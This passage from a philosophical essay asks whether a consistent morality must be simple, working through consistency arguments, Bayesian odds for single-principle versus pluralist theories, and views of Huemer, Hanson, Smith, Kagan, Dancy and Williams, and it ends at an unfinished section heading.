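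He also objected that adding only moves the problem to the choice of numbers. If lying lost 7 points instead of 5, Ruth would tell the truth. She would behave the same way with either number when only honesty is at stake, so she can learn little from everyday life about which to choose. He describes her difficulty fairly, but an agent only has to settle on some numbers to be consistent, and it could pick them by rolling dice.

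Another reader suggested writing exceptions, such as "in this situation, honesty wins over loyalty". He compared this to how experts' rules become more fine-grained and full of exceptions as they gain skill. Each exception closes a gap and makes the morality longer. Kagan and Michael Smith, two philosophers who want a general justification for moral judgments, would ask what justifies the exception, but consistency alone doesn't require that justification.

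However, exceptions can create new circles. Suppose Ruth has a free hour and could phone a parent she misled, visit her friend, or re-mark an exam she marked too harshly. If she has decided that honesty beats loyalty, loyalty beats fairness, and fairness beats honesty, she prefers the phone call to the visit, the visit to the exam, and the exam to the phone call. Four values form six pairs, and only 24 of the 64 ways to choose the six winners avoid a circle. Ruth would have to check her exceptions against one another, but she could correct a circle by changing one exception without removing any.

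The third suggestion was to follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. People do this constantly, and as the commenter pointed out, someone with conflicting rules hesitates and then acts. This resembles what Ross recommended, and it doesn't simplify anything. Whether it restores consistency depends on the feelings. If Ruth's feelings always respond to the same situation in the same way, and never rank options in a circle, she has a consistent ranking even though she couldn't write it down. If they depend on whether she has had lunch, she might pay $20 on Monday to swap one thing for another and $20 on Thursday to swap back. Gustafsson's money pumps don't strictly apply to her, because he assumes that preferences stay fixed, but she would still have spent $40 to end up with what she had at the start.

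### Simple principles can be inconsistent too

Replacing all our moral principles with one wouldn't guarantee consistency. "Prefer whatever is better for somebody and worse for nobody" is short, but it doesn't rank the options when one person gains and another loses, as happens in most hard cases.

"Prefer whatever most people prefer" is better at giving answers, but the preferences it produces can form a circle. Suppose three teachers are choosing between a trip to the zoo, the museum and the beach. The first ranks them zoo, museum, beach; the second ranks them museum, beach, zoo; and the third ranks them beach, zoo, museum. Two teachers prefer the zoo to the museum, two prefer the museum to the beach, and two prefer the beach to the zoo. A teacher who valued only the majority's wishes would have the professor's problem, and would need a more complicated principle to solve it.

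Simple principles do have an advantage when new cases arise. A rule like "maximize welfare" already applies to the next case, but a list of verdicts needs a new entry. Gustafsson faces a version of this problem when he defends completeness, since no limited mind could store a ranking of every possible pair of options. He answers that a calculator doesn't store every sum and only needs a fairly small procedure for working them out.

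But "fairly small" can still be far more complex than utilitarianism. Suppose outcomes differ in 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether Ruth broke a promise. This makes about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, far too many to list. She could instead give each feature a weight, and give each pair of features a correction for when they occur together. That takes 5,050 numbers, which would fit on a phone and would rank all 10³⁰ outcomes without gaps or cycles. The need to handle new cases rules out the bare list, but it still allows moralities thousands of times longer than "maximize welfare".

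Limited agents also have a reason to simplify when they lose nothing by it. The commenter's example was a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Since killing would always lose him more money and power than the thrill was worth to him, he could delete the desire to kill and act as before. Ruth's case is different, because the welfare principle would change her verdict in three cases out of twenty.

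Later in the discussion Ngo put his claim more cautiously. He wrote that agents will systematize to the extent that they value simplicity, which he thinks most of them do strongly, and also to the extent that they have an incomplete picture of the world and value having well-defined preferences across many situations. The commenter accepted that the pull towards simplicity was real but doubted that it was strong, even in humans, and remarked that the simplest values are no values at all. In the first half of his claim, Ngo concedes that the agent needs to value simplicity. The second half is closer to a requirement of rationality, since having well-defined preferences is roughly what completeness means, but Ruth can get those preferences just as well from 5,050 numbers as from one principle.

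Consistency can still affect the choice between theories for someone who already cares about simplicity. The teachers' three principles about lying, injuring and helping sometimes conflict, so a teacher who holds them needs a way to settle the conflicts. If this takes a fourth principle, the addition counts against the set just as splitting one principle in two did, and a teacher who gives simplicity a weight of 0.8 would again switch to maximizing welfare. A teacher who gives it a weight of zero could keep adding principles and exceptions as long as she could store them. To be consistent, she would only have to settle every conflict and avoid cycles.

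## Is the moral truth likely to be simple?

If there are moral truths, the three judgments that conflict with the welfare principle may be false, and Ruth could have a reason to drop them even if she doesn't care about simplicity. The argument for this relies on everyday reasoning. Suppose her computer and her lamp go off at the same moment. Either the power failed, or the bulb burned out just as the computer crashed. Nearly everyone would bet on the power failure, which is the simpler explanation. Michael Huemer's *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009) explains why this is a good bet. Two separate faults could have happened hours apart, so it would be a coincidence if they happened together, whereas a power failure would turn off both devices at once.

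Huemer then supposes instead that Ruth leaves both devices on, goes away for six months, and finds both off when she returns. One power failure is still a simpler explanation than two faults, but power failures are short, so this one would have had to start within a few hours before her return. The bulb and the computer could easily both fail in six months. Two faults are now more likely, and Huemer thinks it would be arbitrary to count simplicity as an extra reason to favor the power failure.

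Zhao uses similar reasoning to argue that realists have a reason to prefer simple moral theories. Injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness all seem wrong. Pluralists, who think there are several basic moral principles, explain each of these with a separate duty. A single-principle theory explains them all by one feature, perhaps that such acts cause suffering. If the duties are separate, injury might have been wrong and promise-breaking fine, or the reverse, and n kinds of act can be wrong or permissible in 2ⁿ different patterns. If one feature decides everything, and there are m candidates for that feature, only m patterns are possible. The single-principle theory therefore rules out more patterns, and gets more support if one of the few it allows matches the moral facts.

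### An example with numbers

Zhao doesn't put numbers on the argument, but we can, using Ruth's twenty judgments. Suppose each is a judgment that a different kind of act is wrong or permissible. Suppose that if pluralism is true, all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) patterns of judgments are equally likely, and that if a single feature decides everything, there are 20 equally likely candidates for it. Suppose also that Ruth's priors, the probabilities she assigns before consulting her judgments, are the same for both theories.

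If she knew all the moral facts, and one candidate feature matched them, the odds for the single-feature theory would be 1/20 to 1/1,048,576, or about 52,000 to 1. But she has only her judgments, which can be mistaken. Let e be the chance that any one of them is wrong, and assume that the errors are independent, so that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If the best-fitting feature conflicts with k of her n judgments, the odds for the single-feature theory are

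(2ⁿ / m) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two terms give the chance that she was wrong in exactly the k cases where she and the theory disagree, and right in the others. Pluralism needs no such terms here, because if each moral fact is like the result of a fair coin toss, she is equally likely to judge either way, however reliable she is. The formula leaves out the other nineteen features, which would make almost no difference at low error rates unless one of them fitted nearly as well.

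With an error rate of 10 percent and two conflicts, the odds are 52,429 × 0.01 × 0.150, or about 79 to 1 for the single-feature theory. With five conflicts, they are 52,429 × 0.00001 × 0.206, or about 0.11, which is about 9 to 1 against it. The welfare principle conflicts with three of Ruth's judgments, so the odds would favor it by about 9 to 1.

| Conflicts | 1% error rate | 10% error rate | 20% error rate |
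|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 1 for | 79 to 1 for | 38 to 1 for |
| 3 | 23 to 1 against | 9 to 1 for | 9 to 1 for |
| 4 | 2,240 to 1 against | about even | 2.4 to 1 for |
| 5 | 222,000 to 1 against | 9 to 1 against | 1.7 to 1 against |

At a 10 percent error rate, each extra conflict with Ruth's judgments divides the single-feature theory's odds by nine, and having a single feature makes up for just under four conflicts. The four teachers had no such way to weigh simplicity against conflicts when they scored their theories, so each relied on how much they cared about simplicity. Ruth's weighting comes from her beliefs about how likely she is to be wrong and how plausible each theory was to begin with. If she had started out thinking pluralism 100 times more likely, she would slightly favour pluralism even with only two conflicts.

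### What a pluralist would expect

The weakest assumption in this example is that pluralism makes every pattern equally likely. Suppose the twenty kinds of act fall under five duties like Ross's, with four kinds under each. For example, Ruth might break a promise to a friend, a pupil, a bank or a dying relative. A pluralist who thinks that promises either matter or don't would expect these four to be all wrong or all permissible. If the same holds for the other duties, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns, compared with 20 for the single-feature theory.

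If both theories fitted Ruth's judgments equally well, the odds would favor the single-feature theory by only 32 to 20. If the five duties fit all twenty judgments and the welfare principle conflicts with three, the odds favor the five duties by about 456 to 1, with the same 10 percent error rate and equal priors.

A utilitarian could object that the pluralist chose the groups after seeing the judgments. There are about 2.5 billion ways to divide twenty kinds of act into five groups of four, and a pluralist who had no idea beforehand which was right would have to spread her probability over all of them. The objection is fair for odd groupings, but four ways of breaking a promise are so obviously alike that she could have grouped them before asking whether any was wrong.

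The same objection applies to the utilitarian's list of features. "Causes suffering" is an obvious candidate, but someone could invent a feature to match any pattern, such as "is a lie told anywhere except at a birthday party, or an injury to somebody other than a burglar". With a thousand candidates instead of twenty, the odds for the single-feature theory fall by a factor of fifty. With a million, the theory is more likely false than true, even if the best candidate fits perfectly. The utilitarian therefore has to exclude contrived features. If his only reason is that they take too long to describe, he is already assuming that the moral truth is likely to have a short description.

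Huemer doubts that arguments of this kind usually work in philosophy. One of his examples is the dispute between physicalists, who think the mind is nothing over and above the physical, and dualists, who deny this. Physicalism looks simpler, but both theories can accommodate whatever scientists discover about which brain events accompany which experiences. Physicalists can revise their account of which physical states underlie which mental ones, and dualists can revise their laws connecting the two. Since neither theory runs a greater risk of being refuted by such discoveries, simplicity gives physicalism no advantage. Huemer found a similar problem in a dispute about whether properties such as redness exist, and concluded that philosophers' taste for sparse theories may be more an aesthetic preference than a guide to truth.

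He didn't discuss ethics in that paper, and the argument has a better chance in ethics because the welfare principle does rule things out. With a fixed account of welfare, it implies that Ruth should break her promise when doing so would produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000. A utilitarian could avoid this result by counting a broken promise as a loss of welfare in itself, even if the friend never finds out. But if he adjusts what counts as welfare whenever a judgment conflicts with his theory, the theory loses the advantage it had from ruling things out.

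### How reliable are the judgments?

Ross would have rejected an error rate of 10 percent for his basic duties. In a passage that Zhao quotes, he said each duty is self-evident "just as a mathematical axiom" is, at least to a mature person who has thought about it enough. If the error rate is zero, a single conflict with one of these duties rules out a theory.

However, Ross was this confident only about which considerations count. He denied that anyone knows which duty takes priority in a particular conflict. If Ruth agrees with him, she can admit that she may have misjudged the choice between 1,000 and 1,001 units and still reject the welfare principle because it gives promises no weight of their own.

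The economist Robin Hanson (2002) argued in *Why Health Is Not Special* that people trust some of their moral intuitions far too much. He compared moral theorizing to fitting a curve to data. If the errors in the data are large, a bump in the points may be only noise, so there is less reason to bend the curve to fit it. He concluded that the more error people expect in their intuitions, the simpler their principles should be, and that someone who distrusts enough of her intuitions may end up with a view as simple as utilitarianism.

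The table only partly supports Hanson. With four conflicts, raising the error rate from 10 to 20 percent raises the odds for the single-feature theory from about even to 2.4 to 1. With two, it lowers them from 79 to 1 to 38 to 1, because the eighteen judgments that agree with the theory become weaker evidence for it. With five, no error rate puts the best-fitting feature ahead. If Ruth's judgments were no better than coin tosses, she would be left with her priors. Hanson's conclusion holds more widely because he adds that priors usually favour simpler models. Someone with such priors who stops trusting her judgments falls back on a preference for simplicity that she already had.

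Hanson thought people should distrust some intuitions more than others. He looked for two signs of error, an origin in historical accident and a hidden bias toward oneself or one's group, and argued that common intuitions about health care show both. On his evolutionary account, our ancestors cared for sick allies partly to show loyalty, and people now misunderstand their own motives for buying care. He recommended finding principles that fit the more reliable intuitions from other areas and applying them to health care.

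Hanson thinks an intuition that might evolve in most intelligent social creatures is more credible than one that arises only in unusual circumstances. His own example of the first kind is "Keep your promises", so by his standard Ruth's conflicting judgments may be quite trustworthy.

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) also sorts intuitions by their likely sources. Like Ross, he thinks intuitions are our only basic evidence about morality, but he rejects Ross's trust in common sense. He distrusts intuitions that are specific to one culture, favour the person who has them, or would have helped that person's ancestors reproduce. His examples include the beliefs that we owe far more to our relatives than to others and that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue. Ruth's judgment about her promise looks less secure by this standard than by Hanson's, because loyalty to a friend is similar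 to these examples.

Huemer trusts formal intuitions most, which limit how moral judgments can fit together without calling anything good or bad. Suppose one act would take a unit of welfare from Ann and give two to Ben, and a second would take one from Ben and give two to Ann. Many people would call each act wrong, because it harms one person for a slightly larger benefit to another. It seems that if each act is wrong, doing both must also be wrong, yet doing both leaves Ann and Ben each one unit better off. Huemer suggests that we might resolve the conflict by giving up the judgments against harming, although he leaves open other solutions. He shows how someone could move towards utilitarianism because she trusts some intuitions more than others, without giving any weight to simplicity.

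But he also warns that general principles often seem true because people think only of typical cases. "Maximize welfare" may seem true partly for this reason, since it gives the expected answer in seventeen of Ruth's twenty cases, and those are the ones that come to mind first.

The odds are also less reliable when errors share a source. Huemer imagines a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two give the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each give a different one. The detective can be fairly sure that the two are right, even though most of the witnesses are wrong, because the odds against two witnesses giving the same wrong number by chance are about 145 million to 1. If the two had talked beforehand, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

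Suppose Ruth's three conflicting judgments all come from an upbringing that put friends first, so that they are either all right or all wrong. If there is a 10 percent chance that they are all wrong, the odds for the welfare principle rise from about 9:1 to about 870:1, because one mistake would explain all three conflicts. But a shared source could also weaken the case for the principle. If her parents were utilitarians who taught her the other seventeen judgments, those judgments would match the principle whether or not it was true, so they would be no evidence for it.

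### Why expect a simple truth?

Zhao uses priors to explain why some realists favor simple theories much more than others do. Naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations because they think the natural world usually has them. Non-naturalists, many of whom are particularists, think moral facts are separate from the natural world, so its simplicity gives them no reason to expect the moral truth to be simple.

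But even naturalists might expect the moral truth to be complex. Marc Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, cites Wesley Salmon's observation that in anthropology and sociology an extremely simple hypothesis may be implausible because it is probably an oversimplification. If moral facts are facts about how people can live well together, the social sciences may be a better guide than physics to how simple those facts are.

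One argument for a prior that favors simplicity is that there is a simplest theory but no most complicated one. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if moral theories can have any number of basic duties, the probability of each number must approach zero as the numbers rise. Huemer discusses this argument for theories in general and notes that it doesn't require the probability to fall at every step. A theory with five duties could be likelier than a theory with one, as long as theories with five million are very unlikely. He thinks a peak at any particular number would look arbitrary. A pluralist might reply that people stand in several different relations to one another, such as friend, debtor and stranger, which makes a handful of duties more likely than one.

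In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams, a British philosopher who distrusted moral theory in general, asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics, if there is such a truth, to be simple. He saw no reason to assume that one or two concepts would be enough to describe it. His question is a good one for anyone who starts with a strong prior for simplicity. But it doesn't refute Zhao's argument, which works with equal priors and requires only that pluralism isn't far more plausible than a single principle at the start.

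Another of Williams's objections may be stronger. The New York Review of Books quotes him as objecting that ethical theories force all human actions and reasons into "some immensely simple model", and reports his view that they leave out the personal projects that give people's lives meaning. If he is right, Ruth's twenty cases may be too favourable to the welfare principle, because they concern pupils, parents and people in danger. She could also consider whether she may spend a year writing a novel when she could do more good by tutoring. If cases of that kind added two conflicts and no agreements, the odds at a 10 percent error rate would change from 9 to 1 for the single-feature theory to about 3 to 1 against it.

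### Can quasi-realists borrow the argument?

Non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes, so they recognise no moral facts for a theory to match. Quasi-realists are non-cognitivists who still want to talk about moral truth. They hold that "it is true that lying is wrong" just means "lying is wrong", so anyone who disapproves of lying is entitled to say both. They could try to restate Zhao's argument without mentioning facts, by saying that injury, promise-breaking and ingratitude are more likely to all be wrong if a single feature determines what is wrong than if the duties are separate.

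Zhao doubts that a quasi-realist can explain what "likely" means here. He cites Michael Smith's objection that disapproval varies only in strength, and that its strength already represents how serious a wrong is. If Ruth disapproves of murder more strongly than of theft because she thinks it is worse, nothing is left to represent how sure she is that either is wrong. Nicholas Makins has proposed that a person's confidence is her lack of ambivalence. Ruth might disapprove of queue-jumping mildly but wholeheartedly, and of euthanasia strongly but with mixed feelings. Zhao replies that the argument also requires conditional confidence, such as how sure Ruth would be that promise-breaking is wrong if only one feature mattered. He also sees no obvious reason why ambivalence should obey the laws of probability.

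A quasi-realist might be able to answer both points. Ruth can imagine believing that only suffering matters and ask how torn she would then be about promise-breaking. As for the laws of probability, suppose her ambivalence determines how much she would sacrifice to avoid acts that might be wrong. If it broke those laws, she might make several sacrifices that she would regard as pointless when taken together, as the professor did when he paid $60 for the job he already had. Someone would still have to prove this for attitudes, which may be harder than for bets on roulette, because no one ever announces which acts were wrong and pays out accordingly.

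Even if that worked, a quasi-realist would have to explain the error rate. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer says that anti-realists lack the notion of a bias that leads people away from moral truth, because they recognise no moral truth independent of people's attitudes. A quasi-realist could reply that when Ruth thinks she may be mistaken, she means that she might change her mind if she were better informed and more impartial. But then the argument becomes a prediction about this improved Ruth's judgments. If she prefers simple principles, her judgments will probably follow a simple pattern because she has adjusted them to do so. If she doesn't, there is much less reason to expect one. The quasi-realist would therefore have to decide whether a preference for simplicity is an improvement before using the argument to support that preference.

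Lange offers another approach that may suit quasi-realists better. He thinks Huemer was misled by drawing his examples too narrowly, only from debates about what exists. Philosophers also study practices, such as giving scientific explanations, and try to state the standards that make some moves in them correct. Lange argues that simplicity can be relevant to this work for some of the same reasons as in science. A quasi-realist could treat moral judgment as a practice of this kind and look for the simplest account of its standards.

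That might help Ruth choose between two accounts that fit equally well, but it would give her little reason to drop three judgments. Lange notes that Rudolf Carnap, whose criteria philosophers often use for such accounts, included agreement with past practice and considered simplicity secondary. Lange doesn't claim that simplicity always counts in an account's favour, and his two main examples are about knowledge and scientific explanation, not ethics.

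Realists can therefore have a reason to prefer simple principles as more likely to be true. The reason is strong for someone who starts out thinking a single principle is plausible and expects about one in ten of their judgments to be wrong. It gives someone like Ross, who considers his basic duties certain, no reason to doubt them. Both could be rational unless rationality dictates their priors and how far they should trust their judgments, and Zhao's argument doesn't show that it does.

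A person who accepts simplicity for this reason would also change her mind under different conditions than someone who values it for its own sake would. If she learned that her three conflicting judgments were very reliable, she would go back to several principles and have no reason to regret it.

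## Does justifying a judgment commit one to general principles?

Suppose Ruth spends the evening with the friend who is due in court, and a colleague asks why. Her reason is that she promised. If the colleague then asks why promises matter, her next answer will probably be more general. If every good reason depends on a more general one, defending her judgments will lead anyone towards a few broad principles, whether or not she likes simplicity.

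Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this idea in the Appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that anyone who reasons about nature has to look for a system in it. For example, someone who finds memory, imagination and wit in the human mind should ask whether they are forms of a single power. Kant didn't think we could know in advance that such a power exists. He treated unity as a goal of inquiry, and paired it with the opposite goal of finding differences between things that look alike. He observed that some thinkers care more about unity and others about variety. He wrote that each side believes it is describing the things themselves, when its view really reflects its attachment to one of the two goals. He was discussing knowledge of nature, and in ethics he worked from a single principle. But even if everyone who reasons must pursue both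 goals, Sidgwick and Ross could still weigh them differently.

### Unifying one's desires

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that unity is part of what makes desires rational. He started from Bernard Williams's view that a person's reasons for action depend on what she would want if she deliberated well from her existing desires. In one of Williams's examples, a man wants to drink from a bottle of petrol because he thinks it is gin. He has no reason to drink it, because his desire depends on a mistake. Williams thought good deliberation could also include deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, or working out what would make an evening entertaining.

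Smith added the search for unity. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Hills (2008) quotes his description of it from another paper: we try to fit each basic desire into "a more coherent and unified desiderative profile". Ruth would ask whether her desires for honesty, fairness, loyalty and rescue are all instances of a more general one, perhaps that people's lives go well. If so, the general desire would justify the specific ones. If one of the four did not fit under a more general desire, she would be inclined to discard it. Smith thought unity makes a set of desires more rational in the same way it does a set of beliefs.

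Hills, who wrote his essay as a philosophy student, replies that Smith's "coherence" has to mean more than freedom from contradiction. Conflicting desires aren't like contradictory beliefs, at least one of which must be false. Suppose a man has only five dollars, wants to give five dollars to each of two charities, and gives it all to the Red Cross. He wouldn't be more rational if he stopped wanting to help the other charity.

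Smith needs a requirement to bring specific desires under general ones, and Hills doubts that there is one. Hills imagines someone who likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant, and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. She might decide that she loves dogs. This would change what she wants, because she would then also favour Scottish terriers, which she might otherwise have disliked. Hills thinks she may take this step but doesn't have to, just as Europeans who had seen only white swans didn't have to conclude that all swans are white.

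The comparison with swans is weaker than the example of the dogs. A European who had seen ten thousand white swans and had no idea what colour to expect next would have been reasoning badly, even though black swans exist. The swans he had seen were evidence about the others because there was a fact about what colour the others were. A fondness for poodles isn't evidence about terriers unless there is a fact about which dogs deserve affection. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, Ruth's specific desires might be evidence for a general principle, but then she is relying on the realist's argument and its assumptions about priors and error rates.

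Ordinary coherence also seems to work in the other direction, from general desires to specific ones. If Ruth wants her pupils' lives to go well and believes that fair marking helps, it would be odd if she didn't want fair marks at all. But she can want fair marks without wanting anything more general.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still holds that some basic desires are under rational pressure to become more unified. His starting point was that if non-cognitivists accept that people should revise their moral judgments to make them more general and unified, they must accept the same about the desires that, on their view, those judgments express. Smith is not a non-cognitivist, but he thinks they would be right about this. However, the argument only extends a requirement from judgments to desires, and someone who gives systematicity no weight when she revises her judgments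 would already reject that requirement for judgments.

### Unified and still arbitrary

Smith now concedes that unity wouldn't make anyone's desires less arbitrary. He imagines that everybody wants just one thing, for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their desires are completely unified, but they might all have wanted some other single thing, and their desires would have been just as unified. Ruth could likewise unify her desires around welfare or around loyalty.

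In 1994 Smith had hoped to solve this problem by arguing that fully rational people would all end up with the same basic desires, whatever they wanted at the start. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objected that nobody expects all rational people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith had already answered that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar.

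Sobel thought this answer worked for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but he is willing to eat it in a situation where he would like it. He opposes cruelty, and he doesn't want to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. People disagree about which of their preferences are ideals. For example, some want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, while others treat fashion as a taste. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree both about which preferences are ideals and about the ideals themselves.

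Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral arguments tend to produce agreement. Sobel replied that many of the people who came to agree already shared a religion, an upbringing or a moral vocabulary, and that some were in no position to object. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and sound reasoning.

Sobel also denied that arbitrary desires are defective. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream has a reason to choose it, even though preferring vanilla would not have been a mistake. If having reasons required all rational people to converge, a disagreement among them would leave Ruth with no reason to avoid pain, a conclusion he found hard to take seriously. If he is right, loyalty can give Ruth reasons even if it falls under nothing more general, and she doesn't need to unify her desires to make them legitimate.

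Smith agrees that his argument for convergence failed. He describes two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. Smith can't say which of them started from bad premises without first assuming what is worth wanting, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Both also have highly unified views, so a shared demand for unity would not have made them agree.

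He has since tried to derive morality from the nature of agency instead (Smith 2025, in *The Ethics of Agency*). The result is two principles that have to be weighed against each other, as Ross's duties do. One is similar to a consequentialist principle and the other to a deontological one, which can forbid an act even when it would do the most good. Smith has not given up simplicity altogether. In the 2024 paper he counts it in favour of a theory of reasons that it explains at least as much as a rival with less. But by that test Ruth would have no reason to switch to the welfare principle, because it accounts for fewer of her judgments than her four values do.

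### Dangling distinctions

In *The Limits of Morality*, Shelly Kagan criticizes "dangling distinctions", differences that we treat as morally relevant even though no more general difference explains why they matter. In his example, a slaveholder looks for a principle behind his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped, and finds that they depend on skin color. A principle based on skin color fits all his intuitions, but this doesn't justify it.

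Kagan applies the same standard to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which is why most people think drowning someone is worse than letting him drown. He finds nothing more general to support the distinction and concludes that it doesn't matter. He argues that we must accept either maximizing consequentialism, which requires everyone to produce the best outcome they can, or a minimal view on which morality makes no real demands. By the same reasoning, Ruth would have to explain why it matters that the person she promised to help is her friend. The ban is a serious challenge to her because it doesn't mention simplicity and most people already accept it in the slaveholder's case.

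Zhao answers that many dangling distinctions don't look arbitrary even after people notice that they dangle. His examples are the distinctions between oneself and others, between friends and strangers, and between doing and allowing. Most people think these distinctions need no justification.

The slaveholder's mistake may also have little to do with dangling. Suppose he explains that skin color indicates rank, and that a gentleman owes help only to people of his own rank. His distinction now rests on a more general one, and he can defend that one by saying that rank preserves social order. His principle is no better than before, because it still leaves out how much the person being whipped is suffering. Someone can reject it for that reason without taking a view on dangling distinctions.

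Even if a general ban sounds plausible, we may be less sure of it than of the judgments it overturns. According to Zhao, someone who lets another person drown may be a coward, but someone who deliberately drowns another is a monster. If Ruth is surer of this difference than of the ban, she should limit the ban.

Zhao's remaining objection is that Kagan needs a dangling distinction too. Suppose Ruth says that lying is wrong because it deceives, that deceiving is wrong because it harms, and that harming is wrong because it makes the world worse. Each answer is more general than the last, but eventually she will run out. Kagan accepts that justifications must end somewhere, and his own end with the difference between producing the most good and producing less. If one distinction can go unsupported, someone has to explain why four can't. Answering that fewer is better assumes the preference for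 simplicity that the ban was supposed to justify.

Kagan might reply that a justification may end only where the importance of the distinction is self-evident. But Ross claimed that his duties are self-evident, and if five of them are, a justification can end at any of the five.

The ban still has some force, as Zhao acknowledges, because people do give up some distinctions when they see that nothing supports them. Ruth might discover that she is stricter about late homework when the pupil annoys her, and be embarrassed enough to stop. Such changes would simplify her morality a little, but they wouldn't make her a utilitarian.

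### Treating like cases alike

Zhao suggests that the ban might also express a moral demand for fairness. If Ruth judges Tom harshly for breaking a promise to a friend, it would be unfair of her to judge Jane leniently for doing so in the same circumstances. Few people would reject this demand, which goes back to Aristotle, but it is much weaker than a demand for few principles.

Suppose acts differ in only three ways: whether they break a promise, whether they injure somebody, and whether they help a friend. There are then eight kinds of act. Tom and Jane each do one act of every kind, and Ruth judges each of the sixteen acts wrong or permissible. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible patterns of judgment. If fairness requires her to judge the same kind of act the same way whether Tom or Jane does it, only 2⁸, or 256, patterns are left, and more than 99 percent are excluded.

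Only eight of the 256 remaining patterns depend on one feature or none. Two of these give the same verdict on every act, and each of the other six condemns either all the acts that have one of the three features or all the acts that lack it. The other 248 patterns, which depend on two or three features, are just as fair to Tom and Jane.

Kagan's demand is stricter. As Zhao describes it, two acts that differ in a single feature must get the same verdict unless Ruth can justify treating that feature as relevant. If she can't justify treating any of the three features as relevant, then all eight kinds of act must be permissible or all eight must be wrong, because changing one feature at a time can turn any kind of act into any other, and the verdict must stay the same at each change.

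To avoid this, Ruth has to treat at least one feature as relevant without deriving its importance from anything else. If she allows only promise-breaking, she has four possible moralities to choose from. With two features she has 16, and with all three she has 256. The weight she gives simplicity could settle how many unexplained features to allow, but fairness to Tom and Jane can't.

### Reasons without principles

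Jonathan Dancy, the particularist, denies that a reason must depend on a general principle. He thinks reasons for belief can reverse from one situation to another, just as reasons for action can. If something looks red to Ruth, she usually has a reason to believe it is red. But if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

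Dancy also distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. Ruth's reason for staying with her friend is that she promised. If her friend had forced the promise out of her with threats, it might have given her no reason to stay. The absence of threats is a background condition, not part of her reason, and there may be many other such conditions that she has never thought about. A complete principle about promises would have to list them all. Dancy thinks Ruth can justify herself without the list, by describing her situation in a way that shows what matters in it and how its parts bear on one another. Her colleague may then come to see it as she does, much as a gallery visitor may come to see why a painting works.

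People seem able to justify judgments without agreeing on the principle behind them. Most people think it would be wrong to push someone onto the tracks in the trolley problem. Zhao lists four rival explanations from philosophers: that pushing uses the victim as a means, that it starts a new harm, that it is a physical assault, or that the harm comes too early in the chain of causes compared with the good it does. Someone who can't choose between these explanations can still have a good reason not to push.

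In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists that people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. If wrong acts had nothing in common except being wrong, the examples would not help people judge the next case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith concluded that the non-moral features of wrong acts must follow some pattern, even if nobody can state it.

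This is a good argument against particularists who deny that there is any pattern, but the pattern doesn't have to be simple. English-speaking children learn to say "big red ball" and not "red big ball" long before they could state a rule, and the standard reference grammars of English are over a thousand pages long.

We can roughly estimate how complex a learnable morality could be. Suppose a child hears ten moral corrections a day for fifteen years and learns from each only whether some act was wrong. That makes 54,750 corrections, each worth at most one bit of information. If she had no inborn leaning towards some moralities over others, she could not learn from them a morality that takes more than about 55,000 bits to describe. The 5,050 numbers that would give Ruth a consistent ranking would take 50,500 bits at ten bits each, just under that limit.

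Real children learn less efficiently than this, but they also learn from stories and explanations, so the estimate could be far off in either direction. Still, the estimated limit is hundreds of times the length of the phrase "maximize welfare".

A child learning moral words has to favor some patterns over others, because any set of examples fits many patterns. She may well guess the simplest one first, but if it is too simple, somebody corrects her and she makes it more complicated. A utilitarian who faces a judgment that doesn't fit his principle instead keeps the principle and rejects the judgment. The way children learn moral words doesn't show that he is right to do so.

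### Where the demand might come from

If the demand for unity doesn't come from reasoning itself, its appeal needs another explanation. Williams, who also doubted that the moral truth would be simple, offered one in his essay *Conflicts of Values* (1979). He argued that conflict between values is a normal part of having them, not necessarily a sign of confused thinking. He thought that when people do need to overcome such a conflict, the need is social or personal rather than a demand of logic or pure rationality. People feel this need more strongly in some historical periods than in others.

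People would feel this need in a modern state, for example. Its officials make decisions about strangers and have to explain them, so they need rules that they can state and defend in public. Williams thought private life is more intuitive and leaves more room for conflict than public rules can. If a parent appeals against an exam mark at Ruth's school, "I considered the paper as a whole and formed an opinion" is a poor answer. The school publishes a marking scheme for this reason, but nobody expects Ruth to publish one for deciding when to visit her friends.

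Explaining where a demand came from doesn't prove that it is irrational. Tax collectors and merchants helped spread arithmetic, and that is no reason to doubt it. Williams's explanation is persuasive only if attempts to derive the demand from rationality fail, as Smith's and Kagan's seem to.

In public life, people also need rules to be explicit more than they need them to be few. Tax codes can run to thousands of pages, partly because legislators want two officials to reach the same answer about the same taxpayer. Ruth's school could replace its marking scheme with the much simpler principle "give each paper the mark it deserves", but it would probably get more appeals.

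## Without moral truth, is the preference useful or only a taste?

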